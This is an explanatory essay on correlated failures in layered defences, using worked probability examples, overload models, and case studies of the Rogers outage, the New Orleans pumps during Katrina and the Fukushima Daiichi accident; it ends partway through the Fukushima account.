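# Why successive layers of a defence do not fail independently

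## What a layered defence is and why failure rates get multiplied

A layered defence is a series of barriers between a source of harm and the people or things it could reach, in which each barrier deals with whatever the earlier ones let through. Engineers usually call this defence in depth, a term from military strategy. Nuclear safety is organised around it, and chemical plants and hospitals also depend on it. AI developers have adopted the idea more recently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) cites Google DeepMind and OpenAI as companies that appeal to it by name.

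Layered defences are attractive partly because spending on any single barrier brings diminishing returns (a thousandth nuclear warhead adds less deterrence than a tenth). A defender with a limited budget may therefore do better to spread it over several barriers, as OscarD (2025) points out in *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*. Layers also appeal because people often estimate how frequently the whole defence will fail by multiplying the failure rates of its barriers, which quickly gives very small numbers. The multiplication is correct only if the barriers fail independently, and in many real defences they do not.

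### A filter and a reader

An office might receive fraudulent emails every day. A spam filter deletes most of them, and an employee has to recognise the rest and avoid clicking their links. The filter and the employee are both layers, which are the individual barriers in the series. Each fraudulent email is a demand, which is an item or event that a layer has to stop. A layer's leakage is the number or share of demands that get through it. Here, the filter's leakage is all the fraudulent email that reaches the employee. A layer's capacity is the most demands it can deal with in the time available. If the employee can carefully check twenty doubtful messages in a morning and two thousand arrive, most won't get a careful check.

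This employee was trained to handle a few doubtful messages a week, with a working filter and enough time to think. Those conditions are the employee's design basis, the engineering term for the volume and type of demand, the time and the working equipment that a layer was designed around. The filter routinely misses the occasional fraud, and the employee can comfortably handle that. If the filter's licence lapses overnight, everything comes through, and the employee faces an unfiltered inbox they were not trained for. This is a catastrophic failure of the filter, in which a layer loses all or nearly all of its function at once.

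Nuclear power stations have the same structure on a larger scale. *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), describes five levels, each of which acts if the one before it fails. At the first level, cautious design and good construction prevent abnormal operation. At the second, control and protection systems correct the deviations that still occur. At the third, engineered safety features handle accidents that the plant was designed to withstand. At the fourth, staff try to keep a more severe accident from getting worse. The fifth is the emergency response outside the plant after a large release of radioactive material.

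Parallel redundancy differs from layers in series. A plant may have several copies of the same pump, all facing the same demand at the same moment, so that cooling continues as long as enough of them run. Similarly, an office might have two employees who each read every incoming message. If each copy can carry the full load alone, losing one doesn't change the others' task. In a series, however, the first layer's failure changes how much reaches the second layer, what kind of demand it faces, and how much time is left. Designers have to consider both arrangements, and the IAEA stressed in a later presentation that the redundant copies within a level must be independent of each other even if the levels are independent.

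### The chain rule and the product rule

For any two layers, whatever the connection between them, the following holds:

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed)

This is the chain rule of probability. Its last factor is the conditional failure probability of the second layer. Two failures are independent if knowing that one has happened does not change the probability of the other. *Probability Tools and Techniques* (2009), a chapter from a course on reactor safety, writes the condition as P(A2 | A1) = P(A2), where the vertical bar means "given". When it holds, and only then, the chain rule turns into the product rule:

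P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails)

The two formulas differ only in the failure rate they use for the second layer. The chain rule uses the rate on occasions when the first layer has already failed, while the product rule uses the rate across all demands.

Suppose the filter misses 1 fraud in 100, and the employee, tested on a random sample of all frauds, falls for 1 in 100. The product rule gives a combined failure rate of 1 in 10,000, so if 10,000 frauds arrive in a year, 100 reach the inbox and one succeeds. But the employee may do a good deal worse on those 100 than on a random sample, because they were good enough to get past the filter.

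| Employee's failure rate on frauds that the filter missed | Both layers fail | Successful frauds out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (independence) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| 1 in 4 | 1 in 400 | 25 |
| Every time | 1 in 100 | 100 |

Every row is consistent with two layers that each miss exactly 1 fraud in 100. In the third row, for instance, the employee would fall for 100 of the 10,000 frauds if shown them all: 25 of the 100 that the filter misses and 75 of the 9,900 that it catches. The separate failure rates, however carefully somebody measures them, cannot tell the office which row it is in. Nor would an ordinary trial help much, since a random sample of 1,000 frauds would contain only about ten that the filter misses. (The error can also go the other way. If the employee happens to be best at spotting just those frauds that fool the filter, the conditional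 rate is below 1 in 100 and the product rule is too gloomy.)

Multiplying failure rates is appealing because it can make a stack of unreliable defences look very safe. Dung and Mai compare a single safety technique that fails 1 time in 100 with a stack of ten techniques that each fail 1 time in 10. If the ten fail independently, they all fail together once in 10 billion times. If their failures are perfectly correlated, the stack fails 1 time in 10, which is ten times as often as the single technique. With the same individual failure rates, the stack's failure rate can fall anywhere between these two figures, depending on how correlated the failures are.

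The chemical industry routinely multiplies failure rates. In layer of protection analysis, an engineer estimates how often an initiating event will occur, then multiplies that frequency by each layer's probability of failing on demand. A layer with a probability of 0.01 has a "risk reduction factor" of 100. Primatech's *Layers of Protection Analysis* states that all the events must be independent, and AIChE, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, lists independence first among the method's core attributes. Practitioners know that plants fall short of this. *Evaluating Protection Layers That Are Not Independent* (2008) deals with layers that are only "almost" independent, and *Quantifying the Conditional Dependencies between Layers of Protections in Event Tree Analysis* (2021) recommends conditional probabilities as more accurate. Missing data is probably a bigger obstacle than ignorance.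 Practitioners have the ordinary failure rate, but to measure the conditional one they must observe or stage the failure of the layer in front.

We should also expect the conditional rate to be the worse of the two in general, because later layers operate in abnormal conditions. The IAEA gives prevention priority over mitigation because a plant's performance generally deteriorates once it departs from normal conditions, making later measures less effective and less predictable. The French engineering reference Techniques de l'Ingénieur reflects this in its summary of nuclear design, in which each level should avoid calling on the next where possible and should allow for the effects of failures at the previous level.

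### Separate layers and independent failures

People often justify the product rule by saying that the layers are separate. "Separate" can mean that the layers exchange no messages, that no layer causes another to fail, or that their failures are statistically independent. The product rule needs statistical independence, and neither of the other two is enough to establish it.

The filter and the employee exchange no messages, but if the filter stops working, the employee receives a hundred times as many frauds as before, and the added workload causes some of the employee's mistakes. An alert that the filter was down would help by putting the employee on guard. Cutting communication between layers can remove one route by which a fault spreads, but it can also leave the second layer operating as if the first still worked.

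Nor does the absence of any causal influence settle the matter. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave an example in 1956 that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) works through with numbers. The leading man and leading lady of a touring theatre company usually eat at the same restaurants. On 1 night in 10 the food is tainted, and then each falls ill with probability 0.8. On other nights each falls ill with probability 0.1. That makes each of them ill 17% of the time overall, and the chance that both are ill on the same night comes out as follows:

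True value: (0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8) + (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.073

Product rule: 0.17 × 0.17 = 0.0289

Neither actor's illness causes the other's, and the two need never speak. But learning that the leading lady is ill should raise the estimated probability that the leading man is ill from 17% to about 43%. If two layers of a defence failed with these same probabilities, the product rule would understate the probability that both fail by a factor of 2.5.

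In the example, the illnesses are independent within tainted nights and within clean nights, so their probabilities can be multiplied within either kind of night. The error comes from averaging over the two kinds of night before multiplying. A designer who can name the conditions that affect both layers, and say how common they are, can therefore still get the right answer by multiplying within each condition and then averaging. When this fails, it is usually because of a condition that nobody thought to list.

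Reichenbach's general principle was that when two events are correlated, either one causes the other or some earlier cause produces both. Philosophers have proposed counterexamples, the most serious from quantum physics, but for pumps and filters the principle is a useful guide to where a correlation might come from. It is less useful for explaining any particular accident. With Reichenbach's numbers, when both actors are ill on the same night, the probability that the food was tainted is about 88%, so roughly one double illness in eight is a coincidence.

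Physical separation can mislead in the same way. An intruder at a guarded nuclear site may have to get past a fence, a wall and a locked door in turn. Gregoire, in *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security*, argues that such barriers are not independent layers, because they only detect or delay, and all rely on a response to the intrusion.

### The Swiss cheese model

Most people who have come across layered defence have seen it pictured as slices of cheese. The psychologist James Reason published the best-known version of the picture in a medical journal. That paper, *Human error* (Reason, 2000), describes each defence as a slice with holes that continually open, shut and move. A hole in one slice does not normally cause harm, but when the holes in many slices momentarily line up, a hazard passes through them all and causes harm. According to *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee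 and Le Coze, 2020), the first version dates from an evening in a pub in 1987, when the nuclear engineer John Wreathall drew overlapping planes on a napkin and Reason added the holes.

Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, gives the usual reading, in which the holes open and close at random and harm occurs when they align by chance. This reading illustrates the product rule. If the holes take up a hundredth of each slice and move independently, a straight line through two slices passes through holes in both 1 time in 10,000. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, whom Larouzee and Le Coze quote, objected in 2011 that in the model "independence of the barriers is assumed".

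The criticism applies more to the drawing than to Reason's text. Reason wrote at some length about "latent conditions", such as understaffing, time pressure or poor equipment, which start with decisions by designers and managers and can leave lasting weaknesses in the defences. One bad decision could put holes in several slices. Larouzee and Le Coze add that Reason always meant the model as an aid to thought and discussion, not as a scientific theory open to refutation. That is a reasonable defence of Reason, but it is less help to someone who relies on the drawing and multiplies the layers' failure rates.

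The picture leaves out any effect that a hole in one slice has on the size of the holes in the next. In the office, if the filter lets through enough messages, the employee has hundreds to judge and no time to judge them, and so makes more mistakes.

A second layer can be more likely than usual to fail when the first has failed, for four reasons. The first layer limits how many demands reach the second, so its failure can send through more than the second can handle. The second layer's design also assumes that the first will control other conditions, such as the type of demand and the warning time, and those assumptions may no longer hold when the first fails. A single cause, such as a fire or a power cut, can disable both layers at once. The demands that get past the first layer also tend to be the difficult ones, which are often difficult for the second layer too.

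## How a failed first layer overloads the second

An employee who can handle the emails that get past a working spam filter can be overwhelmed when the filter stops. A second layer can fail from volume alone, even if it shares no equipment, staff or weaknesses with the first.

### A thousand attackers

In an invented example, a thousand attackers, which could be intruders, aircraft or malicious emails, approach a site with two layers of defence. On a normal day, the first layer stops 900 and lets 100 through. The second layer can engage up to 120 attackers and stops 90% of those it engages. It therefore engages all 100 and stops 90, so 10 reach the site.

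Now suppose the first layer fails completely. All 1,000 attackers arrive at the second layer, which engages 120, stops 108 and has no time for the other 880, so 892 get through. The second layer's failure rate per attacker has risen from 10% to 89%, even though its equipment is in perfect order and it has stopped more attackers than it does on a normal day.

The first layer doesn't have to fail completely to cause trouble.

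| Share stopped by the first layer | Attackers reaching the second | Stopped by the second | Getting through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| 88% | 120 | 108 | 12 |
| 80% | 200 | 108 | 92 |
| 50% | 500 | 108 | 392 |
| None | 1,000 | 108 | 892 |

If the first layer stops 80% of attackers instead of 90%, twice as many reach the second layer. This exceeds the second layer's capacity, so about nine times as many attackers reach the site.

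Next, give the first layer a 5% chance of complete failure, and let it work normally the rest of the time. Its average leakage is:

(0.95 × 10%) + (0.05 × 100%) = 14.5%

The second layer misses 10% of attackers on ordinary days. Someone who applies the product rule will multiply 14.5% by 10% and predict that 14.5 attackers out of 1,000 will get through. The true expected number is:

(0.95 × 10) + (0.05 × 892) = 9.5 + 44.6 = 54.1

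The product rule's estimate is too low by a factor of nearly four. About 82% of the expected leakage comes from the 5% of attacks in which the first layer is down, so data from ordinary days is of very little use for estimating most of the risk.

The error is larger still for the chance of a disaster. Suppose the second layer also has a 5% chance of complete failure, from causes unrelated to the first layer. The chance that more than 500 attackers get through is then 5%, or 1 in 20, because when the first layer breaks down, at least 892 get through whether or not the second is working. An analyst who assumes that both layers would have to break down will multiply 5% by 5% and get 0.25%, or 1 in 400.

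In this example, the analyst was right to treat the two breakdowns as independent, and both happen together 0.25% of the time. The mistake was to count only a breakdown as a failure of the second layer, when being too small for its task has almost the same result. The order of the layers also matters, because only 100 attackers get through if the second layer breaks down while the first is working.

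A second layer with room for all 1,000 attackers would have let only 100 through when the first layer failed, but most of that capacity would go unused on nineteen days out of twenty. Designers therefore have a reason to size a second layer for the number of attackers that the first normally lets through.

### Why a variable load leaks more than a steady one

The example follows a simple formula. If n attackers arrive at a layer with capacity C, and the layer stops a share k of those it engages, then:

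leakage = n − k × min(n, C)

Here min(n, C), the smaller of n and C, is the number of arrivals that the layer engages. With k = 0.9 and C = 120, each of the first 120 arrivals adds 0.1 to the expected leakage, and each arrival after the layer reaches capacity adds 1.

Mathematicians call a function with this upward bend convex. By Jensen's inequality, the average output of a convex function is at least as large as its output for the average input. A defence therefore leaks at least as much under a variable load as under a steady load with the same average, since the extra leakage on busy days is at least as large as the reduction on quiet days.

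If exactly 100 attackers reach the second layer every day, 10 get through each day. If instead 50 arrive on one day and 150 on the next, the average load is still 100, but the number that get through alternates between 5 and 42, for an average of 23.5. Compared with the steady load, 5 fewer get through on each quiet day and 32 more on each busy day. Average leakage rises only if the variation takes the load above the layer's capacity. A load that alternates between 80 and 120 still leaks 10 on average, since the layer can engage everyone on both days.

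The product rule's error has two parts. With a 5% chance of complete failure in the first layer, the average load on the second is 145, which is already over its capacity. A steady load of 145 would leak 37 attackers, so ignoring capacity accounts for 22.5 of the 39.6 attackers the product rule leaves out. The other 17.1 are left out because the load is sometimes 100 and sometimes 1,000, never 145. An analyst who applied the capacity limit to the average load would therefore still be well short of the average leak of 54.1.

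Researchers who model missile defences have measured the same kind of error. *Monte Carlo Layered Defense Model* (Bracken, 1986), written for the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research organisation, simulates a three-layer defence. In one test, 1,500 missiles attack 500 targets. The defence fires 1,500 interceptors at the missiles soon after launch and 2,000 at the surviving warheads in mid-flight, and keeps a few more at each target. Every interceptor has a 0.8 chance of destroying what it is fired at.

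Bracken first calculated the damage from averages. On average, 300 missiles carrying 2,000 warheads survive the first layer, and 400 of those warheads survive the second. Spread evenly, that is at most one warhead per target, which the interceptors there can easily handle. If those interceptors divide their shots evenly among the incoming warheads, the damage comes to 12 units out of a possible 9,700. Bracken then ran the attack 30 times on a computer, deciding every hit and miss at random, and the damage averaged 844 units.

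The difference arises mainly because the warheads aren't spread evenly across targets. Each missile carries several warheads, so if it survives the first layer, it can send five or ten to the same target. Some targets then face none, while others face more than their interceptors can stop, and idle interceptors at one target can't defend another.

| Chance that each interceptor hits | How the last layer fires | Damage calculated from averages | Average damage in simulation |
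|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Shots fixed in advance | 349 | 1,184 |
| 0.8 | Shots divided evenly among arrivals | 12 | 844 |
| 0.9 | Shots fixed in advance | 25 | 246 |
| 0.9 | Shots divided evenly among arrivals | 1 | 126 |

Better interceptors greatly reduced the damage, but the calculation from averages then underestimated it by a larger factor. With even firing, the simulated damage was about 70 times the calculated figure at a hit rate of 0.8, and more than 100 times at 0.9. The model used an attack plan that Bracken made up for illustration, so the sizes of these gaps are specific to that model, but one would expect an error in this direction from Jensen's inequality.

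### How correlation inside the first layer becomes overload

A first layer can also overload the second without breaking down, if its ordinary misses tend to come in clusters. The correlation that matters here is between different attackers' outcomes at the first layer, not between the two layers.

In the invented example, each of 1,000 attackers has a 10% chance of getting past the first layer. If their fates are independent, good and bad luck largely cancel out, and the number who get past stays close to 100. If their fates are correlated, there is less cancelling. The usual measure of spread is the variance, whose square root is the standard deviation. The variance of a total is the sum of the variances of its parts plus a contribution from every pair of parts that are correlated. With n attackers, a probability p that each gets past, and a correlation ρ between the fates of any two, this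 works out as:

variance of arrivals = np(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The term np(1 − p) is the variance under independence. The correlation is multiplied by n − 1 because each attacker can be paired with n − 1 others. With 1,000 attackers, a correlation of only 0.001 nearly doubles the variance.

The second layer's capacity of 120 gives it a margin of 20 over the average load. What that margin is worth depends heavily on ρ:

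| Correlation between attackers (ρ) | Standard deviation of arrivals | Margin of 20, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5 | 2.1 |
| 0.001 | 13.4 | 1.5 |
| 0.01 | 31 | 0.6 |
| 0.05 | 68 | 0.3 |

If failures are independent, the load exceeds the second layer's capacity on about 2% of occasions. At a correlation of 0.05, capacity is only 0.3 standard deviations above the average load, so a slightly heavier load than average is enough to exceed it.

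An ordinary cause such as fog can easily produce a correlation of 0.05, which is small but can be enough to overload the second layer. Suppose half of all days are clear and half are foggy, and the first layer misses 3.3% of attackers on clear days and 16.7% on foggy ones. Its average miss rate is still 10%, and the correlation between the outcomes for any two attackers on the same day is about 0.05. The second layer receives roughly 33 attackers on a clear day and 167 on a foggy one. About 3 get through on the clear day and 59 on the foggy one, for an average of 31, which is three times the leakage under a steady load of 100.

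The fog in this example does not affect the second layer's own equipment. That layer could be deep indoors, with nothing in common with the first, and it would still do much worse on foggy days. Somebody listing the hazards that can damage both layers would not find this shared cause. Testers could also miss it if they sent one attacker a day against the first layer. After several years, they would have a good estimate of the 10% miss rate but would have learned nothing about how many attackers get past together.

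The problem persists in larger systems if attackers' outcomes are correlated. If 100,000 attackers each have an independent 10% chance of getting past the first layer, about 10,000 do, with a standard deviation of only 95, so a margin of a few per cent is ample. At a correlation of 0.05, the standard deviation stays at about two-thirds of the average however many attackers there are. A complete failure of the first layer is an extreme case, since it lets every attacker through at once. If the layer fails completely 5% of the time and otherwise misses 10% of attackers, the correlation between their outcomes is about 0.31.

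### Components that share a load

Engineers and physicists have mostly studied overload in systems whose parts work side by side. When one part fails, the others take on its work, and some of them may then fail too. In a layered defence the load passes to a later layer instead, but the central problem is the same, and the mathematics for side-by-side systems is older and better developed.

One of the simplest models treats a rope as a bundle of parallel fibres, each with its own breaking strength. Pradhan, Hansen and Chakrabarti (2008), in *Failure Processes in Elastic Fiber Bundles*, trace it to a 1926 study in textile engineering. When a weight hangs from the bundle, any fibre too weak for its share of the weight snaps, and the survivors divide that share equally. The added load may snap more fibres, and so on until the survivors can hold the weight or none are left.

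Suppose that the strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and call the weight per original fibre σ. When a fraction U of the fibres survives, each survivor carries σ/U. A fraction σ/U of the original fibres is too weak to carry that much, so the fraction surviving the next round is:

next U = 1 − σ/U

At a weight of 0.20 per fibre, the surviving fraction goes from 100% to 80%, then 75%, then 73%, and settles at about 72%, so the rope holds. At 0.26, the fraction falls to 74%, 65% and 60%. The losses slow to about two percentage points a round near the halfway mark, and the rope seems to be settling, but then they speed up again, and by the fourteenth round no fibres are left.

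The process stops only if U = 1 − σ/U, and that equation has no solution when σ is above 0.25. The average fibre has a strength of 0.5, so adding up the strengths of the fibres would overestimate the strength of the rope by a factor of two. At the critical weight, half of the fibres are still intact, and any additional weight breaks the rest.

At a weight of 0.26, a very large bundle is practically certain to fail totally, even though the strengths of the fibres are independent. The product rule is especially inaccurate here. Any one fibre has a 26% chance of being too weak for its initial share, and multiplying these chances together gives a probability of total failure that shrinks towards zero as the bundle gets larger.

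Power grids behave similarly, because when a line shuts down its current shifts to other lines. In a widely used model that Dobson, Carreras and Newman published in 2005, a disturbance raises the load on every line, and each line that fails adds the same amount to the load on all the others. *Stochastic Load-Redistribution Model for Cascading Failure Propagation* (2009) relaxes this assumption by letting a heavily loaded line pass on more than a lightly loaded one, and some surviving lines receive more than others. Equal sharing also ignores the network's layout, so *Overload-Based Cascades in Multiplex Flow Networks with Partial Functionality* (2026) compares it with a rule under which only a failed component's neighbours take over its work. Equal sharing may still be a fair approximation for some computer networks. The paper gives the example of a 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's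 cloud computing business, in which the failure of a few components caused rerouting across the system and put extra stress on distant ones.

Several of these models produce heavy tails, meaning very large failures are far more common than a bell curve would suggest. *Robustness of Power-law Behavior in Cascading Failure Models* (2016) discusses earlier work that found this pattern at a critical level of loading. *Heavy tails in dynamic flow networks* (2026) reports it in a model that also allows the first failures to be correlated, for instance because several lines run through woodland where trees can fall on them. The average failure size is a poor guide to the risk in such systems, much as an average of 54.1 attackers describes neither ordinary days nor disastrous ones.

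Which component fails first also matters a good deal. According to *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review of this research, losing the most heavily loaded or best connected node can set off a cascade that greatly shrinks the working network. In a layered defence, the first layer usually carries by far the most load. In the invented example, it stops 900 attackers on a normal day and the second stops 90.

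Components that fail together may depend on the same spare capacity. *Capacity-Aware Redistribution Control for Mitigation of Cascading Failures in Networks* (2026) works out when the surviving nodes can absorb all of the displaced load, and how much must go unserved when they can't. Its simulations start with two failed nodes that share a surviving neighbour. A plan that handled each failure separately could count that neighbour's spare capacity twice. Similarly, if an organisation puts one second layer behind several first layers, the second layer might cope with the failure of any one of them but not with two at once.

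In these models, a fibre or a power line stops carrying anything once it is overloaded, whereas the second layer in the invented example keeps stopping 108 attackers however many arrive. If that layer collapsed under overload, a complete failure of the first layer would let through 1,000 attackers instead of 892, which is not much worse. But in a small overload of 121 arrivals, a collapse would let through all 121 instead of about 13. The formula therefore underestimates leakage through any layer that performs worse when overloaded.

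### Overloads in real networks

American telephone companies have unusually good records of overload because, since 1992, they have had to report any outage affecting more than 30,000 customers. *Sources of Failure in the Public Switched Telephone Network* (Kuhn, 1997) sorts the reports from April 1992 to March 1994 by cause. Overloads, in which demand exceeded the network's design capacity, caused 18 of the roughly 300 outages.

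| Cause | Outages | Average length (minutes) | Average customers affected | Share of lost customer minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overload | 18 | 1,123.7 | 276,760 | 44% |
| Acts of nature | 32 | 828.2 | 159,000 | 18% |
| Hardware failure | 56 | 159.8 | 95,690 | 7% |
| Software failure | 44 | 119.3 | 118,200 | 2% |

A customer minute is one customer without service for one minute. Overloads were 6% of the outages but accounted for 44% of the lost customer minutes, because the average overload lasted nearly nineteen hours and covered a large area.

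That share is probably too high. An overload blocks new calls but doesn't cut off calls in progress, and the companies reported every customer the overloaded facility served, including those who never tried to call. A severed cable does cut everyone off, so Kuhn warns against a direct comparison. The categories also don't separate overloads that followed a failure elsewhere from those caused by an ordinary surge in calls. The figures are good evidence that overloads are long and widespread, but weaker evidence of how often one component's failure causes them.

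The companies knew that overloads would happen. Kuhn describes them as a trade-off, since larger networks could have prevented most of them but would have cost more. The network was available more than 99.999% of the time, partly because its switches could route calls around a failed switch. Passing load to another component usually helps, provided that component has spare capacity.

Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a consultants' report for the national regulator, describes a clearer case of one layer overloading the next, at the Canadian telecommunications company Rogers. Routers at the centre of Rogers' network handled traffic for both mobile and fixed-line customers. A filter on the routers around them limited how much routing information, the directions for where to send data, reached the centre. At 4:43 on the morning of 8 July 2022,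 during an upgrade, staff deleted the filter while tidying up the configuration. Routing information flooded into the central routers, which ran out of memory and processing power and began to fail within two minutes. More than 12 million customers lost service, and the outage lasted about 26 hours.

A limit on how much routing information the central routers accepted could have protected them, but Rogers had not set one. The routers had apparently not needed a limit while the filter was working. Rogers also underestimated the chance that the filter would fail. It first rated the upgrade as high risk, but after the earlier phases went smoothly, its risk algorithm lowered the rating to low, so staff did not have to test the change in a laboratory first. When engineers brought the network back, they limited how quickly phones could reconnect, so that millions of them would not cause a new overload.

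Designers of computer systems often accept this kind of exposure for the sake of efficiency. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. A cache (a fast store of recent answers) that handles 90% of requests lets the service accept 3,000 a second. If the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times the requests it can handle. The cache takes the same share of the work as the first layer in the invented example, but here the database has no spare capacity even before the cache fails.

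Such overloads can continue after the original fault has gone. Huang and colleagues call these metastable failures and found that they accounted for at least 4 of 15 major outages at AWS over a decade. The overload most often continues because programs resend requests that get no reply, which gives an already slow system more work.

To reproduce the effect, Huang and colleagues took a database that was successfully handling about 6,200 requests a second and cut its main server's processing power by 80% for ten seconds, then restored it. Attempted requests rose to about 20,000 a second, while successful ones fell by about 90%, to 600, and the system did not recover during the experiment. It did recover when they cut the power by 78% instead of 80%, cut it for nine seconds instead of ten, or reduced the normal load by about 30%.

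A long queue can make matters worse, although it might seem like a sensible precaution. Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, simulated a server that could handle 10 requests a second and normally received 5. They raised the load to 15 for ten minutes and then returned it to 5. With room for 150 requests in its queue, the server never recovered in the half-hour that followed. With room for only 35, it did. A full queue of 150 takes fifteen seconds to clear, but the clients in the simulation waited only five seconds before trying again. The server was therefore spending its time on requests that the clients had already given up on. A queue of 35 clears in three and a half seconds, so the answers still arrive in time. (Queues of cases waiting for a human reviewer can also outgrow the time in which a review is useful.)

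In another experiment, Huang and colleagues built a cache with a database behind it and deleted the most popular items from the cache. Requests that the cache would normally have answered went to the database, which slowed down so much that the requests timed out. The application could refill the cache only with answers that arrived in time, so the cache stayed depleted and the database stayed overloaded. At low request rates, the database had enough spare capacity for the system to recover even when the researchers emptied the whole cache.

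## Other assumptions that fall with the first layer

A database behind a failed cache breaks down because too many requests reach it. Besides limiting the number of demands, a working first layer affects what kind of demands reach the second layer, how much warning the second layer gets, what its operators know, and whether its equipment stays fit to run. Any of these can change when the first layer fails, even if the number of demands stays the same.

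### What else the first layer provides

The first assumption concerns the type of demand. Suppose that 90 of every 100 fraudulent emails carry an infected attachment and the other 10 are plain requests for money. The filter removes every infected attachment but cannot recognise the plain requests, so the employee has only dealt with requests, and spots nine out of ten. Nobody has trained the employee to recognise infected attachments, and they would spot only three out of ten if the filter failed.

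In a normal week 100 frauds arrive, the employee sees 10 of them, and one succeeds. Now the filter fails for part of a morning, just long enough for 10 frauds to come in. That is well within the employee's capacity, but nine of the ten carry attachments:

(9 × 0.7) + (1 × 0.1) = 6.4 successful frauds

The employee's failure rate has risen from 10% to 64%, although the number of frauds to check has not increased. The filter normally catches all of the attachments, so the employee never learned to catch them, even though they were not especially cunning.

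Later layers may depend on the first for warning time. At a guarded site, a sensor on the outer fence might detect an intruder who still needs eight minutes to reach the store. The guards take five minutes to respond, so they arrive with three minutes to spare. If the fence sensor misses the intruder, the next alarm is on the last door, two minutes from the store. The guards still take five minutes, so they arrive three minutes late.

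In security engineering, the critical detection point is the last place where an alarm still leaves the guards enough time to respond. The door is past that point. If each of the two sensors independently detects nine intruders out of ten, only 1% of intruders escape both, but 10% reach the store before the guards do because an alarm at the door comes too late. Multiplying the two miss rates gives the chance of no alarm, which understates the chance that an intruder reaches the store before the guards.

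The information that passes between layers can be as simple as a warning banner. Suppose the filter deletes obvious frauds and puts a banner on doubtful messages. The employee soon learns that messages without a banner are nearly always safe, and spends only a few seconds on each. When the filter stops, no message has a banner, so even the frauds it would have deleted look safe. The designer assumed that a missing banner meant the filter had checked the message, but it could also mean the filter was off. A regular signal that the filter is running would let the employee tell the difference.

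Finally, the first layer may protect the second layer's equipment. If a pump sits behind a flood wall, engineers probably measured its capacity in a dry room with the power on. When the wall fails, water can reach the motor or the electrical panel and stop the pump just when people need it. An inspector checking the pump the day before would have found nothing wrong with it.

### The New Orleans pumps

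Much of New Orleans lies below sea level, so rain cannot drain away by itself. Pumping stations lift it into outfall canals, which carry it to Lake Pontchartrain on the city's northern edge. Earth levees and concrete floodwalls keep the lake and the sea out. If water gets past these barriers, only the pumps can remove it, so they are a second layer of defence.

After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in August 2005, the US Army Corps of Engineers set up the Interagency Performance Evaluation Task Force (IPET) to investigate. According to Processing Magazine's *IPET Report on Flood Control During Katrina*, the investigators treated pumping as redundancy, a "second tier" behind the levees. But the city's pumping stations were not part of the hurricane protection system, and their designers had not meant them to run in a major hurricane.

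The drainage system was designed to handle an inch of rain in the first hour and half an inch each hour after that, or 12.5 inches in a day. The city's pumping stations could move about 29 billion gallons a day (roughly 45,000 cubic feet a second). Katrina brought around ten inches of rain. If the walls had held and the pumps had been in good order, the pumps could have removed much of that water.

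The storm pushed lake water up the outfall canals, and the water broke through the canal walls in three places, one on the 17th Street Canal and two on the London Avenue Canal. Elsewhere water poured over levees and washed them away. The storm was more severe than the system's design criteria, as Processing Magazine reports, but the system also performed worse than its designers intended. The canal walls gave way before the water reached the top.

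The gap in the 17th Street Canal wall was about 450 feet wide. A standard formula for water flowing over a wide sill gives a rough idea of how much it could admit:

flow ≈ 3.1 × width × depth^1.5 (in feet and seconds)

With water four feet deep over the sill, that comes to about 11,000 cubic feet a second. This is only a rough figure, because the real flow varied as the lake fell and the city filled. Pumping Station No. 6, the largest on the canal, could move more than 9,000 cubic feet a second, but it discharges into that same canal. With the wall down, much of the water it pumped out of the city would have run back in through the gap, so the station could drain the city at its full capacity only while the canal was intact.

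The pumps also depended on the inflow stopping. Rain stops after a day or so, which lets the pumps catch up, but a lake keeps flowing in until the levels are equal. In New Orleans that took until 1 September, three days after the storm. At half an inch an hour, the stations needed a full day to remove each foot of water from the area they drained, and the water in the lowest neighbourhoods was more than ten feet deep.

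Only a small fraction of the area's pumping capacity was running during the storm and just after it, because power failed, water got into stations, and some operators had left. Neighbouring Jefferson Parish had sent its pump operators out of the area before the storm for their own safety, which was reasonable but left the pumps unattended. Lake water then flowed backwards through some of the idle pumps into the parish, so for a time the second layer of defence let water in. Crews did not finish draining New Orleans until 11 October, after a second hurricane had flooded parts of it again.

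A bigger pump would have helped very little here, and the investigators looked mainly at the first layer instead. Processing Magazine lists armour on the crests and back slopes of the levees, to stop overtopping water from washing them away, and gates at the mouths of the outfall canals, to keep the surge out. But a closed gate also blocks the route by which the pumps empty the city, so when the Corps built gates after the storm, it had to put more pumps beside them to lift rainwater past. Adding gates to the first layer had changed the conditions in which the pumps, the second layer, had to work, this time with everything functioning as planned.

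### Batteries at Fukushima Daiichi

The earthquake that struck Japan at 14:46 on 11 March 2011 affected fourteen reactors at four nuclear plants on the Pacific coast, according to the Atomic Energy Society of Japan (AESJ). Six were at Fukushima Daiichi, where Units 1, 2 and 3 were running and the others were shut down for maintenance. TEPCO, the plant's operator, said the shaking was nearly equal to what the designers had allowed for. The three running reactors shut down automatically, as intended.

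A reactor that has shut down still produces heat, and its fuel needs cooling for days. The earthquake cut off all power from outside the plant. Twelve emergency diesel generators started up (a thirteenth was out of service). If they failed, batteries could run instruments, valves and controls until the generators or the outside lines came back.

The tsunami arrived about fifty minutes after the earthquake. The original design had allowed for a wave of 3.1 metres, and TEPCO had later raised its estimate to 5.7 metres and then 6.1. The tsunami was about 13 metres high, and water reached around 15 metres above sea level in places, while the ground at Units 1 to 4 was at 10 metres. Seawater flooded basements that held generators, batteries and switchgear (the panels that distribute electricity), and wrecked the seawater pumps that cooled most of the generators.

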